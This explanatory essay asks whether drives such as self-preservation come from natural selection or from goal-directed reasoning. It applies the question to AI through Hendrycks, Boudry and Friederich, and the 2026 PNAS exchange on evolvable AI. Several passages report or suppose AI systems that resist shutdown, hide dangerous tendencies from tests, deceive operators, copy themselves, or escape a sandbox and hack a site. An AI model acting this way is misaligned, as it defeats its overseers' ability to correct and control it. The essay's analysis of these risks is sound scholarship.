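# Which Human Motivations Come from Natural Selection, and Which Would Any Intelligent Agent Have?

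## How selection can produce a desire, and what else could

People want to stay alive, resent being wronged, and look into things that bring them no obvious gain. Many care about strangers, and nearly all treat their own choices as free. Evolutionary psychologists trace such motivations to natural selection. Other writers argue that an intelligent agent would try to stay in existence whatever its ancestry, because doing so is useful for almost any purpose. Still others hold that people learn much of what they want from experience and from one another.

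AI has sharpened the dispute because AI systems are the first capable agents that did not evolve biologically. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich describe optimists who argue that machines, having no evolutionary past, will not hunger for power. They also describe two replies, that self-preservation helps with nearly any goal and that a kind of selection acts on AI systems too. Judging between these positions requires a few concepts, mostly from evolutionary biology.

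### Three conditions for selection

Natural selection is change in a population because heritable variants differ in how many copies they leave. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the statement from which much later discussion starts. It has three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
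- Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves. If longer legs help a wolf catch prey, and cubs take after their parents, long legs become more common over the generations without anybody choosing that outcome.

The conditions for natural selection include neither DNA nor scarcity. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents through culture. His example of selection without scarcity is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, one of which divides faster. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, then after three hours each founder of the fast strain has 512 descendants and each founder of the slow strain has 64. A culture that began half and half is now 89 per cent fast, though no bacterium starved or had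 to die.

Molecules, which have no minds or desires, can also meet all three conditions. Lewontin reports experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let bare RNA molecules multiply in a test tube with a copying enzyme. With a chemical present that hinders copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes, so the mutant took over.

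The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry lists several counterexamples to Lewontin's wording, including a population whose variants differ only in generation time. A later version of the conditions, from 1978, refers to the number of offspring each variant leaves, but on a simple count per parent, every dividing bacterium leaves two, whether it divides quickly or slowly. Other populations meet the conditions but don't change, because selection keeps several variants in balance. The looser idea is enough for questions about motivation, as long as we count copies over a period of time rather than per parent.

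### Why animals feel hunger and not a wish for descendants

Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, but it has produced animals that want food, warmth, sex and safety rather than animals that want to leave copies. Tooby and Cosmides (2005) explain why in *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*. Running helps an animal when it runs away from a lion but not when it runs towards one, so what matters is the link between information and behaviour. Circuits in the brain make that link. Mutations change the circuits, and selection keeps those whose links led to more copies. Fear links signs of danger to flight, and hunger links a low store of energy to an interest in food, but neither circuit has to represent genes or grandchildren.

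An animal that only wanted to spread its genes would have to work out, in every situation, which action would lead to the most descendants. Tooby and Cosmides argue that no device could do this, even in principle. The weaker claim that animals could not do it in practice would also explain why they evolved other desires. An animal tastes its food within a second, but the food's effect on how many great-grandchildren the animal has shows up long afterward. Animals also lacked the concept of a gene until some humans formed it very recently.

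The taste for sugar is the usual example of a desire produced by selection. As *The Human Sweet Tooth* explains, sugar carries calories, and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous, so sweetness was a good sign of safe energy. Most newborn mammals, including humans, prefer sweet tastes. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues, 2025) cites infants' facial expressions and sucking as evidence. But the liking is for the taste, not for the benefit it used to signal. Antifreeze contains ethylene glycol, which is sweet and poisonous, and it causes a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. LessWrong's *Adaptation Executors* makes the same point about people. If taste buds tracked reproductive success, overfed people short of vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

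Comparisons between species mostly support the evolutionary account. Cats are indifferent to sugar. In *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, Li, Li and colleagues (2005) found that one of the two genes for the mammalian sweet receptor is missing 247 base pairs in cats and yields no detectable protein. A tiger and a cheetah had the same deletion. Several other lineages of meat-eaters lost the working gene independently, which fits the idea that selection preserves a taste for sweetness where it is useful. But the Canadian otter and the ferret also eat meat and have the gene intact, according to the review *A Matter of Taste*, so diet alone cannot explain the loss. Birds lost the usual sweet receptor long ago, but in nectar-eating hummingbirds, according to *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)*, a receptor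 for amino acids evolved to detect sugar.

Tooby and Cosmides make the general point in an often-repeated sentence: "Organisms are adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers." They observe that men pay for sex they hope will produce no child, and that sperm banks have to pay men to donate. They also observe that in wealthy countries, the people who can afford more children choose to have fewer.

Executing circuits and pursuing reproduction could be two descriptions of the same behavior at different levels. Whether the second description suits an organism depends on how well it predicts what the organism does. A chess program only executes instructions, but people can predict its moves well by supposing that it is trying to win, even in positions that its makers never saw. The supposition that humans are trying to reproduce fails soon after contraception and sperm banks appear, and a list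 of narrower desires (for sex, for status, for the company of children) predicts their behavior better.

### Adaptations and by-products

An adaptation is a trait that exists because its effects helped ancestors leave more descendants. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives a fuller definition, in which the trait recurs across generations and develops from a genetic basis together with stable features of the environment, and that basis spread because the trait dealt with some recurring problem better than the alternatives did. A by-product is a trait that exists because it accompanies an adaptation, not because selection favoured it for itself. For example, bones are white because of the minerals that make them hard, but the whiteness didn't help ancestors survive or reproduce. The remaining traits come from chance.

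Desires can be by-products too. Tooby and Cosmides discuss a mechanism that dampens sexual interest between people who spent their first years together. For most of human history those people were siblings, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding. Unrelated children who grew up together in small groups in Israeli kibbutzim showed little sexual interest in one another as adults. The aversion to siblings looks like an adaptation, and on the definitions above, the aversion to unrelated playmates is a by-product of it.

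The past tense in these definitions matters. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) distinguishes being adaptive, which means promoting reproduction now, from being an adaptation, which is a claim about a trait's history. A trait can be one without being the other. Reading glasses help people thrive but aren't inherited, while the craving for sugar was useful for a long time but now contributes to diabetes. Biologists infer that a trait is an adaptation mainly from how closely its design fits an ancestral problem, though this method has its own difficulties.

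### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps to reach another goal. A child who asks for sweets wants the taste for its own sake. A marathon runner who hates energy gel swallows it only because she wants to finish, and she would skip it if she had another way to keep going.

People easily confuse this distinction with the evolutionary one. A child wants sweets for their own sake, not as a means to calories or grandchildren, even though a liking for sweetness exists because calories helped her ancestors to reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides trace the mistake to confusing the evolutionary process with the psychological mechanism it produced. Natural selection has no goals, and an animal's goals need not mention what made them useful. Selection can therefore make animals want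 something for its own sake that was once merely useful.

The same holds for staying alive. An animal may dread death, or the things that usually precede it, without any further purpose. Another agent might dread nothing and still avoid destruction, because it couldn't finish its projects if it were destroyed. Boudry and Friederich separate this second reason from arguments about selection because, if it applies at all, it would apply even to systems that selection had not shaped.

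### Selection without survival

Survival pressure is the part of natural selection that works through staying alive, as distinct from mating, helping kin or social standing. Popular accounts often treat it as the whole of selection. But selection can occur without any deaths, as it did with the bacteria in the broth, and it can even favour dying to help relatives.

The reasoning runs through shared genes. Relatedness, written r, is roughly the chance that a relative carries a copy of a given gene through recent common descent. It is one half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for first cousins. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, built a mathematical model of selection among relatives, and biologists now call its central result Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping relatives spreads when

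r × B > C

where C is what the helper loses and B is what the relatives gain, both in expected offspring.

Suppose an animal dies saving three full siblings that would otherwise have died, and each animal's reproductive future counts as one unit. The cost is 1, the benefit is 3 and the relatedness is 0.5, so the left side is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1. One copy of the gene is lost with the dead animal, and on average one and a half are saved in the survivors. For two siblings the sides are equal, which is why Hamilton wrote in a short 1963 paper that such an animal would give its life for more than two brothers. For half-siblings it would take more than four. The result also depends on age and health. An old animal with few offspring still to come has less to lose, and saving siblings past breeding adds nothing to the benefit.

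Hamilton claimed that creatures under this kind of selection will *appear* to maximise what he called inclusive fitness, though they don't have to calculate it. Inclusive fitness is an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by relatedness (r). One of his examples, recounted in The Conversation's *Origins of altruism*, was a bird that draws a predator's attention to itself by giving an alarm call.

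When a honeybee worker stings a large animal, her sting tears out of her body and stays in the victim, and she dies. *Appetite for self-destruction*, a study of stingless bees that sacrifice their lives to bite intruders, explains that the detached sting helps the colony because it goes on pulsating, delivers more venom and gives off a scent that alarms other bees. A worker normally has no offspring of her own, so in Hamilton's terms she loses little by dying, and the nest she defends holds the brood, the food stores and the queen. Even so, selection favours suicide only where it does more for inclusive fitness than a defence that the worker survives. Bumblebees also sting, but *Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period* notes that they lack the honeybee's mechanism for self-amputation.

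Selection can also favour a gene at the expense of the body that carries it. Lewontin describes gene variants in house mice that are passed to more than their fair share of offspring, apparently because the sperm that carry them survive better. Mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile. So we can't conclude that a creature will put its own survival first just because selection shaped it. We would also need to know how its ancestors reproduced and whom they could help.

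### Three meanings of "independent of survival pressure"

Calling a motivation independent of survival pressure may mean that, historically, survival pressure did not cause it. The honeybee's readiness to sting would qualify, and so would any desire that spread because it helped individuals win mates. Selection still produced these traits, so a motivation can be independent of survival pressure in this sense and still be a product of evolution.

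The phrase can also mean that selection is not acting on the trait now. Li and colleagues infer this for the cat's broken gene from the mutations it has accumulated. Armitage and colleagues make a related but weaker claim about humans, suggesting that a strong liking for sweetness may be less adaptive where food is plentiful. Neither observation is evidence about where the trait came from, because a desire that does nothing for reproduction today may have been essential to survival for a hundred thousand years.

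Most of the debate, however, is about whether the motivation would appear in an agent that had never faced survival pressure. Such an agent might be a machine, though there is dispute over whether the way people build and choose AI systems already exposes them to something like survival pressure. Human ancestry cannot settle whether an agent without that pressure would have the motivation. Humans could fear death because of selection, and an unevolved planner could still avoid destruction for its own reasons. Likewise, even if reasoning would recommend a desire, humans may have acquired it without any reasoning.

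### Four sources of a motivation

A motivation can come from natural selection, from reasoning about how to reach the agent's existing goals, from learning, or from deliberate design. Design belongs on the list because people now build agents. Tooby and Cosmides wrote in 1990 that selection is the only known process, apart from "intelligent manufacture", that creates complex functional design.

The same behaviour can have very different causes. Suppose four agents stop at the top of a staircase. A young goat stops because its ancestors avoided drops and so left more descendants than goats that didn't. A toddler stops because she fell last week. A delivery robot stops because an engineer wrote a rule against rolling into empty space. A cleverer robot, with no such rule and no record of a fall, stops because it calculates that a fall would break it and prevent the delivery. If the delivery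 is cancelled, the cleverer robot loses that reason to stop, but the other three agents still stop.

Sources also combine within one agent. Armitage and colleagues describe several routes to a person's attitude to sweet food. Newborns already like it. People can learn a lasting dislike of a particular food's taste if they fall ill after eating it. They can also reason from a goal, as when thinking about a food's effect on their health puts them off it. These sources overlap, since the capacity to learn itself evolved. Tooby and Cosmides expect the brain to contain specialised learning systems and default preferences that experience then adjusts. On that view, it is often better to ask what selection supplied and how experience changed it than to ask whether a human desire is evolved or learned.

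Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in a desire between people is due to genes, though readers often take them to show where the desire itself comes from. In earlier work that Armitage and colleagues review, genes accounted for about 41 to 49 per cent of the variation in how much people like a strong sugar solution, and 27 per cent for a weaker one. These percentages don't explain why humans like sugar at all, because a gene that selection has spread to everyone causes no differences between people, and so a twin study can't detect it.

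## The view that such desires come from selection, and the dispute over whether AI is subject to it

Many people who expect AI systems to have no wish to survive, and some who fear that they will, agree about where goals come from. They think that intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but does not supply them, and that animals have their goals because of natural selection. On this view, whether an AI system would want to survive depends on whether something like natural selection has acted on it. The two groups disagree about whether it has, so they reach opposite conclusions.

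### Intelligence without a survival instinct

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the optimistic case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence so defined is an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, and like them it does not produce a drive to dominate. People link the two, they suggest, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win status and so reproduce. They argue that AI systems have no such ancestry and never needed a survival instinct, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

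Zador and LeCun take their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely associated with testosterone than with intelligence.

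The contrast between the sexes in elephants and orangutans suggests that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to dominate, though two species are a small sample. It doesn't suggest the same about wanting to live, because both species evolved and even the animals with no interest in rank avoid danger. Zador and LeCun therefore have only their general argument that selection produced the survival instinct.

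In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry cites a related complaint from the psychologist Steven Pinker, that the AI debate rests on an incoherent term, "superintelligence", and needs more input from cognitive science. Boudry objects to the word "goal". He argues that an evolved creature's goals are lasting drives, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it, whereas a programmed goal is a narrow target that applies in a particular context. He thinks people who use one word for both unwittingly assume that a machine with a target also has a self to protect.

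Zador and LeCun discuss only the goals that people deliberately set, so they don't consider whether a machine could come to want survival through reasoning or learning.

### What machine learning selects

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the technology researcher Drexler (2025) accepts that selection shapes AI systems and asks what that selection acts on.

In biological evolution, selection acts on whole organisms. Every living thing descends from an unbroken chain of DNA copying going back billions of years, and organisms that couldn't survive long enough to reproduce left no descendants. Drexler therefore regards self-preservation as the foundation of every other animal capacity.

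A machine-learning system, by contrast, consists largely of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training changes them in small steps, each of which reduces the system's errors on some task. Drexler finds selection at four levels of this work:

- Parameters: training keeps the settings that make fewer errors.
- Architectures: researchers keep the network designs that learn efficiently and perform well.
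- Training procedures: researchers keep the methods that reliably produce useful systems.
- Data: developers keep the datasets that lead to the behaviour they want.

No system at any of these levels gains anything just by lasting, and it often isn't clear what would have to last. One AI product may run dozens of models, each only for a brief task. A fleet of deployed systems can pool what each has learned, so the knowledge lasts even though no individual system does. Drexler concludes that AI systems by default show what he calls responsive agency, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role.

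His list shows that nobody rewards persistence for its own sake, but natural selection didn't either. It favours whatever leaves more copies. So we should ask whether a tendency to keep going would improve a system's score on its tasks. It might for a system that works on a project for days and scores nothing if somebody switches it off halfway, but it could hardly help one that answers a single question and stops.

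Drexler allows for this in a note, where he lists several ways AI systems could develop self-preserving behaviour, including reinforcement learning (training by rewards for the results of actions), imitation of the people in the training text, and commercial pressure. He calls the resulting risks contingent because they depend on choices that developers can change. His claim is therefore about what happens by default, which is weaker than the claim in his title. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry makes the stronger claim that a desire for self-preservation must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. This leaves out most of the possibilities in Drexler's note.

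### Hendrycks's argument that selection will make AI selfish

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler suggested that machines might evolve and predicted that they would one day hold supremacy over the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview recorded between 2016 and 2019 that natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first, unless people programmed them correctly.

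The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks turned the thought into a systematic argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He agrees with Zador and LeCun that selection tends to make creatures selfish, but he denies that AI has escaped it. As Boudry and Friederich report it, the argument runs as follows:

1. There are many AI systems, and they differ from one another.
2. Some are fitter than others, in the sense that they do better in the competition for use and further development.
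3. Some features of AI systems get copied into later ones more than others do. With this step, all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold.
4. Companies and governments compete, so they adopt the most effective agents they can get and hand over more and more decisions to them. The most effective agents will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.
5. The circumstances that produce altruism in nature will probably not arise between humans and AI systems far more capable than they are.
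6. Selection will therefore favour selfish systems, and because software generations are short, it will do so quickly.

The fourth step doesn't require anyone to want a selfish machine. Suppose two firms use AI agents to buy advertising. One agent waits for a person to approve each purchase, and the other buys at once. If the second firm grows faster, other firms copy its agent, and human oversight shrinks even though no manager set out to reduce it.

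The fifth step relies on the biology of helping. Animals help kin and others who are likely to return the favour. Humans and AI systems share no genes by descent, so their relatedness in Hamilton's rule is zero, and kin selection would not favour AI systems that help humans. Returning favours works only while each party has something the other needs, and Hendrycks doubts that humans would have much to offer systems that surpass them at everything.

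In an appendix, Hendrycks explains why he bases his concern about AI on selection rather than on earlier accounts. Those accounts, he writes, often depend on a flaw in training, such as one that leads a system to value the means to a goal as if they were the goal. He considers selection a more robust mechanism because it does not require a particular flaw. He also describes fitness in physical terms, writing that an AI agent becomes fitter when it uses more free energy or when its information occupies more space and time.

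That definition of fitness concerns how far something spreads, and a thing can spread without wanting anything, as Spiegelman's RNA molecules did. Fitness would lead to a desire to survive only if the systems that spread best were those that value their own existence. This is close to true of most wild animals, but Boudry and Friederich deny that it is true of AI systems as people now develop them.

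### Natural selection comes in degrees

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but object that a great many other processes do too. The conditions don't specify where new variants come from or what determines which variants multiply, so selection by a dog breeder and selection by a drought both meet them. Hendrycks acknowledges that he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, because he considers it of little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich accept this as a point about definitions, but reply that his conclusion depends on the difference, because wild animals became selfish through blind selection, in which nobody chose which animals would breed.

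To make the contrast more exact, Boudry and Friederich borrow the idea of Darwinian spaces from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who introduced it in a 2009 book. Each dimension of a Darwinian space measures one way in which a population can resemble the clearest cases of natural selection. Some populations score high on every dimension, while others are marginal. Most computer viruses, for instance, multiply at different rates but have no source of mutations. The table lists the dimensions on which they think AI development departs furthest from the clear cases.

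| Dimension | Clear cases of natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Often deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of the steps | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From many sources, including competitors' products |
| What decides which variants multiply | Blind circumstance | People with some foresight |

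They also ask where mutations in AI would come from, a question Hendrycks leaves open. In cells with a nucleus, at most about one error per ten billion DNA letters copied survives proofreading and repair, and these surviving errors are part of what selection acts on. Digital copying also produces errors, but it is unclear whether they would matter compared with the changes designers make on purpose.

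Not all of these differences make selfishness less likely. Bacteria also inherit from many sources, and picking up genes from unrelated lineages makes them harder to control. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a commentary on the debate, notes that bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved, instead of waiting for the right mutation. An AI system might likewise find and incorporate the code it needed to replicate. Large steps and inheritance from many sources make AI development an unusual case of natural selection, but they could also make adaptation faster. The more hopeful conclusion rests on the last row of the table, which Boudry and Friederich themselves call the most important.

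### AI development as domestication

Boudry and Friederich think AI systems resemble domestic animals more than wild ones in that last respect. Biologists usually define domestication by control of reproduction, which was already the defining criterion in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*. In domesticated selection, people decide what to copy, while in feral selection, whatever copies itself best spreads without them.

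Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or prevent them from breeding. This selection meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced animals that are close to the opposite of selfish. People likewise decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5 did not arise because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and left copies of itself. Developers also try to remove systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, which puts those traits at a disadvantage.

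AI systems that people select, as they do domestic animals, could still be dangerous. Breeders deliberately made some dogs vicious, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Drexler, who independently made the comparison with domestic animals, worries instead that if developers keep the systems that please people, those systems may become very good at pleasing people but bad for them, as social media algorithms did when companies optimised them for engagement.

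One objection to the comparison with dog breeding is that a sufficiently intelligent AI system, unlike a dog, might work out the selection criteria and behave well only until it has been selected. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish to have a reason for pretending, so the objection assumes what it was supposed to explain. If deceit arose by natural selection, it would have to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers reacting.

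This is a good answer to the claim that selection would *create* selfishness under human supervision. It is weaker if the selfishness comes from another source, such as training text full of self-interested people, because it would then persist unless selection removed it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument does not rule out other catastrophes involving deception, which they set aside as not Darwinian.

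Hendrycks's argument about competition like that in advertising, where no single firm intends the outcome, needs a separate answer. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where rival companies made flying steadily safer because passengers demanded safety and governments regulated it. The security failures behind the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that commercial pressure would weaken its standards. Competition can therefore improve safety when customers, courts and regulators reward it.

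Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aircraft. It has far more uses, and engineers understand its inner workings less well. Plane crashes are also public, whereas a company that buys an AI agent may see only that the agent gets its work done, not how it would behave with more power. Aviation therefore supports the claim that competition needn't select for danger, but it is weak evidence about traits that buyers can't observe.

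### The exchange over evolvable AI

The debate reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The two correspond closely to domesticated and feral selection.

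Both kinds of selection already exist in software. Programmers have used genetic algorithms since the 1960s. These generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best by a human standard, vary them and repeat. The ecosystem kind occurs in Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. No human judges the programs, and Boudry recounts that parasites evolved among them, followed by parasites of those parasites. The programs never leave their isolated computing environment, and there is no evidence that they want anything. But Tierra shows that selection in software can produce behaviour that serves copying at the expense of others.

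The disagreement starts with systems in between. Müller and his co-authors think some current techniques are moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine in particular. That system takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent to decide whether to keep it. In this way the agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry replies that the tests are standard sets of programming problems chosen by humans, so humans still determine which agents reproduce. He is right about this system under the definition of domestication that both sides use. But the system does show that people can automate nearly everything in the cycle except the choice of test.

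Müller and his co-authors have a broader objection to the comparison with farm animals. Breeders changed the colour of fur, the taste of milk and the size of corn stalks, none of which helps an organism escape its breeder, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans stay in charge of other species. An organism can also be dangerous without superior intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate mammals without having a mind.

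Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for strength over several decades, and programs that can beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than the early ones. This shows that greater ability at a task need not bring a wish to escape. But the objection is about abilities that would make escape possible, such as writing software, using a network or deceiving an operator, and chess programs have none of these.

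Müller and his co-authors also say that talk of domestication assumes a single breeder. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify it, and some users will select for virality, getting past filters or skill at attack. Boudry considers this breeding too, with many breeders instead of one, as with medieval crops and dogs. He adds that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one selfish type. Both can be right, because a criminal who breeds AI to evade filters is still a breeder and is likely to produce a system that other people cannot control.

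### Whether control selects for escape

The PNAS paper's most far-reaching claim is that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of evolving AI will select most strongly for the ability to evade that control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria and pesticides for resistant pests. Boudry accepts this reasoning for AI systems that already reproduce on their own.

Selection applies differently to AI while people do the copying. Suppose that a developer has 1,000 candidate systems, that 20 of them have some dangerous tendency, and that 2 of those 20 hide it in tests. The developer removes the 18 that the tests catch. This cuts the dangerous share from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent (2 of 982), but both of the dangerous systems that remain are ones that hide the tendency in tests.

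Whether the survivors spread depends on who makes the copies. Bacteria that survive an antibiotic multiply by themselves and fill the space left by the dead ones. The two hidden systems multiply only if the developer copies them, and hiding merely makes them look as good as the 980 harmless ones. To spread, they would need a further advantage, such as being better at their work because of the dangerous tendency. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) mentions a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which would provide such an advantage, but doesn't measure how large it is.

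In a PNAS commentary condensing his arguments, Boudry objected that the original paper overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. The reply, published in July 2026, makes several points relevant to this question.

One is that developers of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, because they can't read its dispositions off its parameters, and behavioural tests easily miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 independent tests have only about a one in ten chance of revealing the fault. Boudry responds that breeders judged animals and plants by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That's true, but he and Friederich had already noted that crops such as potatoes sometimes turned poisonous in the process. How reassuring the precedent is depends on how bad the worst failure could be, and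 poisonous potatoes harm far fewer people than the failures Müller and his colleagues have in mind.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks language models pick up deceptive behaviour from human writing and have no self-interest in it. In biology, he argues, deception can help the deceiver's genes spread, whereas how well a deployed model deceives has no effect on whether it propagates. Yet in his earlier essay he wrote that AI companies respond to such behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. If they do, a model's chance of being the ancestor of later ones does depend on whether the companies catch it deceiving. Müller and colleagues say it doesn't matter whether deception evolved or came from training, because either way it gives a system leverage over people, which could help it start replicating.

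The reply also cites research in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and other research in which language models exploited security holes to copy themselves onto other machines. Müller and colleagues say these abilities did not evolve, but they think the abilities could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Selection would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences and persist long enough for the better replicators to displace the rest.

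A commenter on Boudry's response cited a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The commenter took it as proof that the line between domesticated and feral systems had collapsed. The incident is evidence that developers don't always control what their systems do. It is much weaker evidence that they have lost control of how those systems reproduce, because a break-in doesn't by itself produce a population of varying descendants.

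### What feral selection would produce

Both sides agree on what would happen if people lost that control. Boudry and Friederich write that AI systems which competed for resources and reproduction over many generations might well strive to preserve themselves and resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release one, by accident or on purpose. Müller and his co-authors want centralised human control over AI reproduction, which they say must be absolute and complete.

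Even here, selection may not make individual programs self-preserving, because it preserves whatever gets copied, which may not be the individual. A program can have thousands of exact copies, and the relatedness between exact copies is 1. Hamilton's rule then reduces to B > C, so a copy that accepts deletion to let two others run would help the program spread. Feral selection among such programs might produce individuals as expendable as honeybee workers, in a lineage that was very hard to eradicate. As copies mutated and diverged, they would compete with one another, and each could evolve a stronger concern for its own survival.

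An AI system that escaped and became feral would also start with the traits its developers had selected, including any docility they had managed to produce, and natural selection would need time to change them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have returned to the wild, notes that domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive there, though feral populations do establish themselves.

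One point of disagreement is how much time selection would need. Boudry speaks of thousands of generations in one essay and of millions in the other. If a program took an hour to copy itself, a thousand generations would take about six weeks and a million would take 114 years. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that evolvable AI could pass on what it had learned and redesign itself on purpose, without waiting for lucky mutations. That would make the process faster but, by Boudry and Friederich's reasoning, also less blind. A system clever enough to plan its successors would choose their traits, which might or might not include a drive to survive.

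The other disagreement is about how close AI is to reproducing without people. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay from a biologist's point of view, describes a meeting at which Joshua Lederberg, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve into humans' successors. The essay argues that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. Hendrycks thinks that market competition already amounts to natural selection of the relevant kind. Müller and his co-authors think that AI is dangerously near the threshold but has not crossed it, and Boudry thinks that it is still far away.

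Nobody in the exchange offers a way to measure the distance. Rana and Singh (2026) make that complaint about the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published a week after the reply. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of both the model and the whole system of agents around it, so that regulators could tell when a deployment had become able to evolve.

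## The view that almost any goal gives a reason to stay in existence

Many of the people most worried about AI agree with Zador and LeCun that intelligence doesn't supply goals, but they think having a goal is enough to make an agent protect itself. An agent that no longer exists can't pursue anything, so an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to stay in existence, whether or not natural selection shaped it. This is the standard example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals.

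### The argument step by step

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) opened *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist people who tried to turn it off, although nobody had given it a drive to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in general terms in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The AI researcher Stuart Russell made it memorable in *Human Compatible* (2019) by pointing out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The reasoning has six steps:

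1. An agent has a final goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. The agent has not yet achieved the goal, or has to keep working to maintain it.
3. The agent's own actions make success more likely.
4. An agent that somebody has destroyed or switched off can't act.
5. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid destruction, even if it doesn't value its existence for its own sake.
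6. Steps 2 to 4 hold for nearly all final goals, so most intelligent agents would try to stay in existence.

Step 3 has exceptions. If a second robot will fetch the coffee anyway, the first can shut down and its goal will still be achieved. Bostrom therefore considered keeping its final goals, in a sense, more basic for an agent than surviving. A successor with the same goals can continue an agent's work, but an agent that stops wanting paperclips will make fewer of them no matter how long it survives.

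The inference from step 5 to step 6 is weaker than it looks. Bostrom joined the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise choose not to protect itself when self-protection would damage something else it values. Thorstad adds that the usual conclusion about AI requires a much stronger claim, that many agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

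The bank example shows that an agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it, because its other values outweigh that reason. The example doesn't establish whether AI systems will have such values.

### The 2019 exchange

An early version of the dispute dates from February 2016, when LeCun wrote on Facebook that an AI could take over the world only if somebody specifically designed it to be malevolent and unstoppable. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) answered that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolence, and that the worry was about instrumental goals that happen to harm people. He quoted Russell's observation that a system optimising a few variables will often push the others to extreme values, including some that people care about.
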